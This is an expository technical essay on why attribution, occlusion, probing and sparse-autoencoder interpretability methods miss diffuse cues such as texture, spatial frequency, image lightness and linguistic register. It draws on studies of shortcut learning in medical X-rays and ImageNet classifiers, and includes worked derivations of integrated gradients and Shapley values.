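# Why interpretability methods struggle with diffuse cues such as texture, frequency, style and register

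## What diffuse cues are and what the methods report

Interpretability is the study of why a trained neural network gives the outputs it does. One of its main uses is checking that a network does its job for the right reasons. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case, in which an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. Suppose the tag sits in a corner, and a second network does the job equally well by relying on how light the whole image is, perhaps because the clinic that sees the most arthritis has a scanner that makes lighter pictures. Many interpretability methods return a copy of the X-ray with the important pixels marked. A correct picture for the first network would mark the tag, but it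 is hard to say what a correct picture for the second would look like.

A cue is any property of the input that changes the model's output. The tag is a localized cue, because a few identifiable pixels carry it. In text, a few tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes in) would carry a localized cue. Lightness is a diffuse cue, because much or all of the input carries it jointly. Neither kind of cue is necessarily a fault, and the texture of tissue may be exactly what a diagnosis should rest on. A cue is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without being part of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as scans from a new hospital.

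Medical images contain both localized and diffuse shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) separates visible signs, such as chest tubes or rulers beside skin lesions, from global information about how a hospital collected its data, such as the "style" a scanner gives every image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found both in one study of chest X-rays. Technicians had placed a metal token in the corner of the image, and how they placed it differed between hospitals. Two departments of one hospital also used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's archived images had inverted colors, so air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they inspected the images by hand.

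### Three ways to be diffuse

A texture is diffuse because it repeats. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) treats textures as stationary by definition, meaning their statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Its texture model passes an image through a network and records, for each layer, how strongly every pair of learned filters responds together. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the record for filters $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the result doesn't record where the filters responded. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) also models textures as stationary, and assumes that the image is large enough for averages over it to be close to the true ones. Any large enough patch is therefore sufficient to identify the texture. Something similar held for the X-rays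 that Zech and colleagues studied. They trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from and divided each image into 49 regions. In images from one of the hospitals, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

Other cues look spread out only because of how the input is represented. Take a row of $N$ pixels and add a faint wave, $A\cos(2\pi kn/N)$ at pixel $n$. Nearly every pixel changes, but none by more than $A$. The Fourier transform rewrites the row as a sum of waves, where the added wave changes only the coefficients for frequency $k$ and its mirror image $-k$. A single spatial frequency is therefore diffuse in pixels but localized in frequencies. A single bright pixel, by contrast, spreads evenly over all frequencies. This matters in practice because Geirhos and colleagues count high-frequency patterns that are almost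 invisible to the human eye among the shortcuts that networks learn.

Register is the variety of language that fits a situation. A passage is formal or casual because of how often many ordinary language choices occur across it. Unlike a texture, which is still present in a small patch, the register of news prose can't be found in a single noun.

These cases overlap. Average lightness is an aggregate of all the pixels, since any one pixel may be dark in a light picture, but it is also a single Fourier coefficient, the one at frequency zero. When a cue has a simpler description like this, a method that works in that description may find it easily.

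### Style and register in text

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation and its communicative purposes. Its typical features serve those purposes. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are talking to each other. Very few registers have words or constructions of their own. Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, but conversation uses more pronouns and fewer nouns. The evidence for a register is therefore how often its features occur, and a single occurrence of one feature is weak evidence.

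For Biber and Conrad, style also concerns features that are common throughout a text, but these features reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period and have no such function. Biber and Conrad use the term "genre" for the conventions that structure a complete text. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the beginning or end, like the opening of a letter, which makes it a localized cue.

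Researchers in language technology use these words more loosely. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, observe that "style" in this field covers formality and sentiment, although formality is closer to register and sentiment is arguably content. *Neurobiber* (2025) applies the word to variation between individuals, groups and domains, and describes it through features such as how often the passive voice occurs. An experiment on "style" may therefore vary something quite local. For example, if every formal prompt in a data set begins with "Dear Sir", a model can respond to those two words, and a method that finds them has not found a register.

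The same caution applies to the search for hidden objectives, which are goals or tendencies that a model acts on without its users or developers knowing. A trigger is the input condition under which a hidden behavior appears. The usual example is a particular word, but an overconfident tone or the layout of an exam question could also be one.

### What the methods take in and give out

Attribution methods take one input and one output, such as the network's score for "arthritis", and return a number for each pixel or token that represents its share in that output. For images, people usually draw these numbers as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Others measure change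 against a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that general attributes such as color and contrast do not belong to individual pixels, so saliency maps usually do not highlight them directly. Even a clearly marked region can be ambiguous. In an example from *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the marked pixels of an animal could stand for the shape of its head, its ears or the color of its fur.

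Occlusion removes or masks part of the input, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) uses a version of this method, perturbing an image to find the regions that affect the output. The result is again a map of locations, but each value comes from an actual change to the input. The user chooses what to remove, usually an image patch or a span of text.

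The other families work on activations, the internal vectors that a network computes for an input. A concept vector is a direction among those activations. To find one, a user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and collects examples with and without it. A simple classifier then finds the direction that separates the two groups. The best-known method of this kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports how often a small step along that direction would raise the score for a given class. The concept doesn't have to correspond to a region of the input, so a user can test "dark image" as well as "striped", but the user has to think of the concept first.

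A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations and predicts a property of the input. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, attach one to each of several layers of a medical image network. Each probe averages the activations over all positions and feeds the averages to a single linear layer, so it can detect a property that has no specific location. These probes predict the diagnosis and give a confidence for each layer. A probe can also predict a suspected cue, such as the scanner or the register of a prompt. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model's output may not depend on it.

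A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned features. It is trained to balance accuracy against the number of features used, and nobody has to name a property for it to look for in advance. Each feature is a direction in the activations, ideally with a meaning that a person can name. People usually find the name by reading the passages where the feature is most active. A language model computes one activation per token at each layer, so the SAE returns a short list of active features and their strengths for each token.

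An attribution graph connects such features to explain one output token for a single prompt. Its nodes are features at particular tokens and layers, and its arrows estimate how strongly one feature influenced another on the way to that output. Because a full graph would be too large to read, researchers keep only the strongest nodes and arrows.

The form of these outputs suggests where the methods might struggle with diffuse cues. Attribution and occlusion identify locations in the input, while SAEs and attribution graphs identify features at individual tokens. Concept vectors and probes can test for a property of the whole input, but only if the user already suspects it.

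### A question that experiments can answer

Testing whether diffuse cues are harder to find than localized ones requires comparing cues that influence the output equally. Otherwise, a method that finds a strong localized cue but misses a weak diffuse one may only be responding to the difference in strength.

To measure a cue's influence, Adebayo and colleagues take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class in question. They then add the cue and calculate the share of images that the model switches to that class. They call a model "spurious" if this share is above 0.85, and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. The same method would work for lightness or register.

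Published comparisons do not always satisfy the condition. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted a translucent watermark in 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. In a separate study, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, which moved average lightness from a half to about a third or two thirds of the full scale. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cue no longer went with the class. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. It fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for the watermark and from 0.97 to 0.64 for lightness. Both networks had clearly learned their cue, but the network trained with the diffuse cue, lightness, lost far more, and the two networks were doing different tasks.

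Boland and colleagues come closer to a match. They trained networks on chest X-rays with faint random noise on every pixel, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They measured a cue's influence as the difference between the share of diseased cases a network caught when the cue agreed with the label and the share it caught when the cue did not. When the cue predicted the label perfectly in training, the difference was 1.00 for the noise and the fixed square and 0.99 for the randomly placed square. When the link was weaker, at 75%, the differences were 0.45, 0.39 and 0.20 respectively. Equal exposure in training does not guarantee equal influence, so experimenters have to measure each cue's influence.

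To judge whether a method has found the cue, we also need to know what the model relies on, and we can't learn that from ordinary test data. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. The network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, a diffuse cue that differs between the classes because the moons are smaller. All three rules work on test pictures that resemble the training pictures.

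A planted-cue test trains a model to rely on a known cue and checks whether an explanation reveals it. A whole-input edit changes one property of the entire input, such as the register of a prompt with its content held fixed, and checks whether an existing model's output changes. Correlation alone is a poor substitute for these tests. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports a chest X-ray classifier that ranked patients slightly better when the film's rotation agreed with the usual frequency of the disease than when it did not, a gap of 0.046 in AUROC. Filling in the black corners of rotated films, an obvious possible cause, cut the black area from 4.6% to 0.2% of the film but left a gap of 0.051, so the cause lay elsewhere in those images.

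Diffuse cues make both kinds of test harder to run. With a localized cue, the experimenter knows which pixels a heatmap should mark. Adebayo and colleagues confined all their planted cues to known areas for this reason, even when the cue was a blurred background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) also defines an "effective region" for each of its manipulations, including one that dims the image center. If the cue is the lightness of the whole image, that region is the whole image, and a uniformly gray heatmap would get a perfect score.

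Editing the whole input can also destroy evidence that the model uses legitimately. Boland and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions with no planted cue. On test pictures with planted cues, the difference in the share of malignant lesions caught was still 0.41 for the noise, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for the squares. They suspect that noise damages useful texture. A change in the output after such an edit is therefore weak evidence of a learned shortcut unless researchers have also tested the edit on a network that never learned the cue.

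## Texture, frequency and other whole-image cues in image classifiers

Researchers mostly find out which diffuse cues an image classifier uses by altering images and recording how its predictions change. Some alter only the test images. If accuracy then falls, the network may have relied on what they removed, or the altered images may differ too much from the ones it was trained on. Others also alter the training images and train a new network on them. Its accuracy shows whether the remaining information is enough for the task, but a network trained on ordinary images might use different information.

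### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognize objects by their shape or their texture. CNNs slide small learned filters across an image in many successive layers. The networks in the study were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on drawings of edges. But the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so they could have done worse because the pictures were unfamiliar.

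The cue-conflict test uses images closer to natural ones. Each combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues made them by style transfer, which combines a photograph of an object with a picture of a texture. An algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until a network's filter responses at each position resemble those for the photograph. At the same time, it brings the summed filter products from the previous section, which record texture, close to those for the texture picture.

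The researchers made 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude the substantial share of answers that matched neither cue.

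The preference for texture also depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues built a second version of ImageNet, Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph took on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81% of cases.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what the cue-conflict test measures. When two cues disagree, the network may classify the image by the more conspicuous one, even if it depends heavily on the other in ordinary photographs. The test also compares only shape and texture, leaving out color.

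Critics also object to the images. Style transfer copied color and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a "chair texture" still contained recognizable bits of chairs. The texture also filled the background. Because a CNN adds up local evidence across the image, it could draw texture evidence from the whole image but shape evidence only from the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

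Burgert and colleagues instead remove one cue at a time and measure the remaining accuracy. They took 50 images for each of 16 categories, mostly images a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To break up an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts, which they call local shape. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but mostly keeps strong edges. To remove color, they converted the image to gray.

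Each of the twenty participants saw each image in only one of its versions, for 200 milliseconds, and chose a category from an alphabetical list or answered "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained after each edit.

| | 3×3 shuffle (overall shape) | 6×6 shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Gray (color) |
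|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet, another CNN | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The architecture alone does not determine this dependence, since newer training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained after the 6×6 shuffle. A newer training recipe does not always help, though, as the EfficientNet results show.

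The table's comparison between texture and shape is less direct than it looks, because the edits differed in strength. On 800 ImageNet images, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score, while the 6×6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have reduced classifier performance more, but it would probably have damaged the shapes as well. Gaussian blur, which left only 35% of the texture score, left only 66% of the shape score.

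Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. To test their effect, the researchers pasted only the borders of an 8×8 shuffle onto intact images. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these and 0.07 on the fully shuffled images. The borders alone therefore lowered the score considerably, but losing the arrangement clearly lowered it further.

Texture also mattered more on a harder task. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62% of accuracy remained after smoothing and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

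Part of the disagreement is over the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues apply it to any stationary region, so a picture full of bottles is a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues use it for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they classify a bottle's contour as local shape even if it recurs many times. A network that recognizes elephants by the strong creases in their skin could count as texture-biased under the first definition and as relying on local shape under the second. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that uses small patterns more than an object's outline.

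Photographs of objects may also be poorly suited to studying diffuse cues. Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50 networks trained on other kinds of images. Smoothing substantially reduced accuracy on all five remote-sensing data sets, and so did removing color. This makes sense, since a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline. Results on medical data sets varied more. Removing color greatly reduced accuracy for most networks, but not on chest X-rays, which were already gray. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on retinas and skin lesions.

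Training history also mattered. Remote-sensing networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less from smoothing or the removal of color. The use of a diffuse cue therefore needs to be measured for a particular network and task, since general claims about CNNs are a poor guide to either.

### Filtering by frequency

Smoothing weakens fine detail without specifying exactly what it removes. A frequency filter is more precise. It applies the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ to the image $x$, keeps some of the waves and turns the result back into an image:

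$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \cdot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest. A low-pass filter keeps slow variations, so the image looks blurred. A high-pass filter keeps fine detail. A band-pass filter keeps a range in between, and a band-stop filter removes such a range.

*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tests whether classifiers learn frequencies in a fixed order. Earlier research had found that networks predicting continuous quantities learn low frequencies first. In other earlier tests, which the paper reviews, most networks were more sensitive to noise at middle and high frequencies. Wang and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and built four artificial data sets of small images made from waves. In each data set, one class contained waves from a single band, with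 a different band each time. ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four cases, even when its waves came only from the highest band. The order of learning depended on how well the frequencies separated the classes.

Another class contained waves from all four bands. When Wang and colleagues removed two of the bands from the test images, accuracy on this class changed by only one percentage point for networks trained on two of the data sets. These networks could recognize the class from part of its spectrum. Wang and colleagues call a set of frequencies that a network uses this way a frequency shortcut.

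They then looked for frequency shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and recorded how much the network's error grew. This is close to attribution, with frequencies in place of pixels. They then filtered the images of every class to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the error most. The network still recognized container ships from the frequencies selected for that class, but it also tended to label other objects as container ships when their images were filtered the same way. The result for Siamese cats was similar.

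Wang and colleagues found that the selected frequencies could correspond to textures, shapes or colors, depending on the class, so a frequency shortcut does not have to be high-frequency or invisible. Larger networks and common ways of varying the training images did not fully prevent such shortcuts. Testing on new data doesn't always expose them either, because the new images may contain the same frequencies, so the network only appears to generalize.

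The experiment with photographs calls for some caution, because an image with 95% of its frequencies missing looks nothing like the training images. The filter also makes all the images look somewhat alike, and if that shared look happens to resemble stacked containers, the network may label any object "container ship". The experiment is good evidence of what the network will classify as a container ship, but weaker evidence of what it uses to classify unfiltered photographs.

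More accurate networks seem to rely more on low frequencies. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, inferred this from the frequency content of heatmaps for more than 150 networks. A heatmap's frequency content shows how finely its scores vary from pixel to pixel, which need not match the frequency of the cue.

Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall and so carries most of the information about where the edges are. In their second test, Garity and colleagues combined the phases of one image with the amplitudes of another and checked which image the network's answer matched. More accurate networks classified by phase more often, but even the best reached only about half of human performance. Networks that classified by phase also tended to choose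 shape in the cue-conflict test. These results support the idea that many networks still make considerable use of amplitudes, which are a property of the whole image.

### Predicting race from X-rays

In all these experiments the researchers chose the cue, but in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied networks that used a cue nobody could identify. They trained the networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.91 on images from other hospital systems. Radiologists know of no visible sign that would let them predict race from these images.

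Obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability to predict patients' race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues also capped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, and networks trained on the altered images still reached about 0.95.

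Next they filtered the images by frequency and trained new networks on the results. With a low-pass filter, performance fell sharply only when the images were already very blurred. With a high-pass filter, it remained high even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. So either coarse structure or fine detail is enough for a good prediction. But these networks were trained on filtered images, so the results don't show which of the two a network trained on normal X-rays would use. In a separate experiment, the researchers blurred only the test images, and AUROC dropped to between 0.64 and 0.72. The original network may therefore have relied on fine detail, even though a network retrained on blurred images could predict well without it.

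The researchers tested in two ways whether the cue to race was in a particular part of the X-ray. First, they divided each image into a 3×3 grid and trained networks on images with one square blacked out, or on one enlarged square alone. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the results for distinguishing White patients from others. AUROC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was blacked out. With only one square, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row and 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row. In the bottom row, it was 0.75 for the side squares and 0.60 for the center square.

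The second approach began with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps in a late layer of the network according to their effect on the output. Five radiologists examined the heatmaps, and the researchers found no region that consistently informed the predictions. They then covered the marked regions and tested the original network again. Its AUROC fell but was still at least 0.67. The size of the drop suggests that the marked regions mattered, though a large rectangle over an X-ray could also disturb a network that had never seen one. Either way, some information about race remained outside the marked regions.

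Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each shade of gray, discarding all information about location. The best model to predict race from these percentages had an AUROC of 0.77. It used pooled data from several hospitals, so it could have gained from recognizing the hospital. On single data sets, comparable models scored between 0.58 and 0.74. The mix of grays carries information about race, but far less than the full image.

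The shades of gray in an X-ray depend partly on how a technician takes it, so the settings could carry the information about race. Burns and colleagues tested this with images from one model of scanner, at a fixed tube voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. A CNN that received the full images still had an AUROC of 0.99, so voltage and exposure cannot be the whole explanation. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later evidence that recording parameters, such as the patient's position relative to the beam, contribute substantially. Such a cue would change the geometry of the whole image, but a single metadata entry could describe it.

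The strong result for X-rays may not extend to other medical images, such as ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, including at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions transferred poorly. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

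Gichoya and colleagues think that networks trained to diagnose disease appear to use information about race, given known differences in how well such networks work for different groups. Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious. When they trained a network to detect disease and used a probe to predict race from its activations, the AUROC was 0.64 on images from the same source and 0.62 on external ones. A similar test in *Reading Race* gave 0.80 to 0.86, but Sutariya and Petersen excluded side views, kept one image per patient and varied the training images more. They also cite work in which disease networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet, which is a reason to doubt that the disease networks learned to detect race through diagnostic training.

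Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove the cue. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs left the AUROC for race at 0.64 on images from the same source and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 on external ones, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race on external images further, to 0.57, but the AUROC for disease fell from 0.74 to 0.70. No edit reduced race prediction to chance, as one would expect if the information is present both inside and outside the lungs.

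### Repeated patterns and properties of the whole image

Some of these cues are small patterns that occur in many places, while others exist only at the scale of the whole image. One way to distinguish them is to test how well a network classifies images from small pieces. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small squares and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. With squares of 9×9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so much of what identifies an ImageNet class is a local pattern. When both networks were trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%.

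This doesn't mean that an ordinary network treats an image as a bag of pieces. A BagNet using 33×33-pixel squares reached 86.4% on ImageNet, but the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy in the 6×6 shuffle, even though the pieces there were slightly larger, at about 37 pixels wide. The scores measure different things, but they suggest that either an ordinary network depends on the contours that run between the pieces or the cuts badly disrupt it.

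The cue for race in chest X-rays is partly repeated across the image, since several separate ninths of the image are each enough for a good prediction. But a ninth of a chest X-ray is a large area that can contain ribs, lung and soft tissue together, so these results don't show that the cue is as small as a patch of fur.

The mix of grays in an image and its average lightness are properties of the whole image. A dark corner shows little about the rest of the image, and rearranging the pixels does not change either property.

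Frequency shortcuts can be detectable in small patches or only across most of the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave with about 25 cycles across the image completes one cycle every 9 pixels. A faster wave is a small repeating pattern that a BagNet with 9×9 patches could detect in any patch. A wave with only two or three cycles looks like a gentle gradient in each patch, so identifying it takes most of the image.

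## Why a score for each pixel or token hides a diffuse cue

The scores in a heatmap can be accurate by the method's own definition without showing that the cue is a diffuse property, such as a slow wave across the image or the image's average lightness. How this happens depends on the scoring formula and on how the input carries the cue.

### Four formulas

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the score for arthritis, for an input with elements $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

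Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by moving in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the change in output, $\sum_i A_i=f(x)-f(x')$. This property is called completeness.

Leave-one-out occludes one element at a time and gives element $i$ the score $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$. These scores need not sum to any particular value. If either of two words is enough for the output, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

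Shapley values come from game theory. Start with an empty input, add the elements one by one in some order, and record how much the output changes as each arrives. An element's Shapley value is its average change over all $n!$ orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the elements in $S$ are present, this equals

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

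Shapley values are complete, but there are too many orders to calculate them exactly for an image. SHAP, a popular method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values instead. Even one order takes $n$ runs of the network, while Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give two elements the same score if they play the same role in the function and have the same values. This is reasonable, but when thousands of pixels carry a cue equally, each pixel gets only a small share of the credit.

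### Dilution

Suppose a network outputs the average brightness of a 224×224 image, where black is 0 and white is 1. The image has $n=50{,}176$ pixels, so $f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$ and the gradient is $1/n$ everywhere. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives pixel $i$ a score of $x_i/n$. For an all-white image, the output is 1 and each pixel scores about 0.00002. A second network outputs the average brightness of a 100-pixel tag. If the tag is white, each of its pixels scores 0.01, about 500 times as much, although each network's scores add up to 1.

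Software usually rescales a heatmap so that its highest score has the strongest color, which hides differences in the size of the scores between maps. After rescaling, the map for the tag shows the tag, and the map for average brightness, with scores of $x_i/n$, is a copy of the picture. On an X-ray, the bones would stand out against the dark lungs, and a radiologist could easily conclude that the network was examining bones. Planted-cue tests on trained networks have found heatmaps that follow lightness in much this way.

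Switching to another formula helps little. Because the function is a plain sum, leave-one-out and Shapley values give the same map as integrated gradients if they also replace pixels with black. A mid-gray baseline would give dark pixels negative scores, and a white baseline would make all scores negative or zero. The gradient map is uniformly gray, which is correct for this function but looks as if the method failed.

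Small scores are also easy to lose in noise. Suppose each pixel's score has an independent random error of about 0.0001. The scores of the tag's pixels are a hundred times larger than this error, while those of the all-white image's pixels are well below it. The white image's scores are detectable only when added together, because independent errors partly cancel in the sum. The total is 1, with an error of only about $0.0001\times\sqrt{50{,}176}$, or 0.02.

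The same problem limits shortcuts for long texts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that provably estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error $\varepsilon$. The number of model runs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ and, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, does not depend on how many pieces the text has. But if a cue is spread evenly over $n$ pieces, each score is only about $1/n$. The error must be smaller than that to detect the cue, so the number of runs grows with the length of the text.

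### One wave, many pixels

Pixel scores have a simple relation to the picture when the cue is average brightness, but when the cue is a frequency, they can form a pattern that differs from the cue.

Take a row of $n$ pixels, measure brightness from mid-gray, and use mid-gray as the baseline, so $x'_i=0$. Let $\theta_i=2\pi ki/n$ for a whole number $k$ between 0 and $n/2$. Suppose the network outputs the energy at frequency $k$, scaled so that a wave of amplitude 1 has energy 1:

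$$f(x)=\frac{4}{n^2}\left[\Big(\sum_i x_i\cos\theta_i\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_i x_i\sin\theta_i\Big)^2\right]$$

Now let the input be the pure wave $x_i=\cos\theta_i$. The first sum is $n/2$ and the second is 0, so the output is 1. The gradient at the input is $\frac{4}{n}\cos\theta_i$. Because $f$ is quadratic, the gradient grows in proportion to $\alpha$ along the path from the baseline, and its average is half its final value. The integrated-gradients score is therefore

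$$A_i=\cos\theta_i\cdot\frac{2}{n}\cos\theta_i=\frac{1}{n}\big(1+\cos2\theta_i\big)$$

These scores add up to 1, as they should, but they spread over the whole row and vary between 0 and $2/n$. They also form stripes at twice the frequency of the cue, because the bright and dark peaks of the wave both contribute positively. This is one way a heatmap's frequency can differ from the frequency the network uses.

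If the wave shifts by a quarter of a wavelength, the output is still 1, but the pixels that scored highest now score zero, so the two heatmaps highlight different pixels. Leave-one-out produces stripes in the same places, but its scores are nearly twice as large and add up to $2-2/n$ for an output of 1.

The same calculation becomes simple in terms of frequencies. Write the input as a sum of waves, $x=\sum_j z_jb_j$, where $b_j$ is a wave and $z_j$ its coefficient. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the path, the total credit can be divided in two ways:

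$$f(x)-f(x')=\sum_i x_i\bar g_i=\sum_j z_j\,(\bar g\cdot b_j)$$

The first sum has one term per pixel, and the second has one per wave. Both have the same path and total. Since $f$ depends only on the wave at frequency $k$, that frequency gets the entire score of 1 and every other frequency gets zero. The usual Fourier transform splits this score between $k$ and its mirror image $-k$.

The pixel map is therefore unhelpful because of the choice to score pixels, not because of integrated gradients itself. Practical methods for images can attribute outputs to frequencies, but someone has to choose how to describe the input. That choice is harder for text because no standard transform turns formality into a single coordinate.

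### Redundancy

In both examples so far, each element made some difference. Now suppose a prompt contains 60 formal words, and a model outputs 1 if at least 20 of them are present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them leaves 59, so the output is still 1 and every leave-one-out score is exactly zero.

Shapley values do better. Whatever order the words are added in, the twentieth changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. Each of the 60 words is twentieth in one sixtieth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/60, or about 0.017.

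Many methods remove random combinations of elements and fit a linear model to the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this to find which parts of a text led a language model to a statement. It keeps or removes each part, usually a sentence, with equal probability. If it treated the 60 words this way, about 30 would remain on average. The output would change only when fewer than 20 remained, which would happen in 0.3% of cases. With 64 random masks, there would be an 82% chance that the output never changed, and the fit would then give every word a score of zero.

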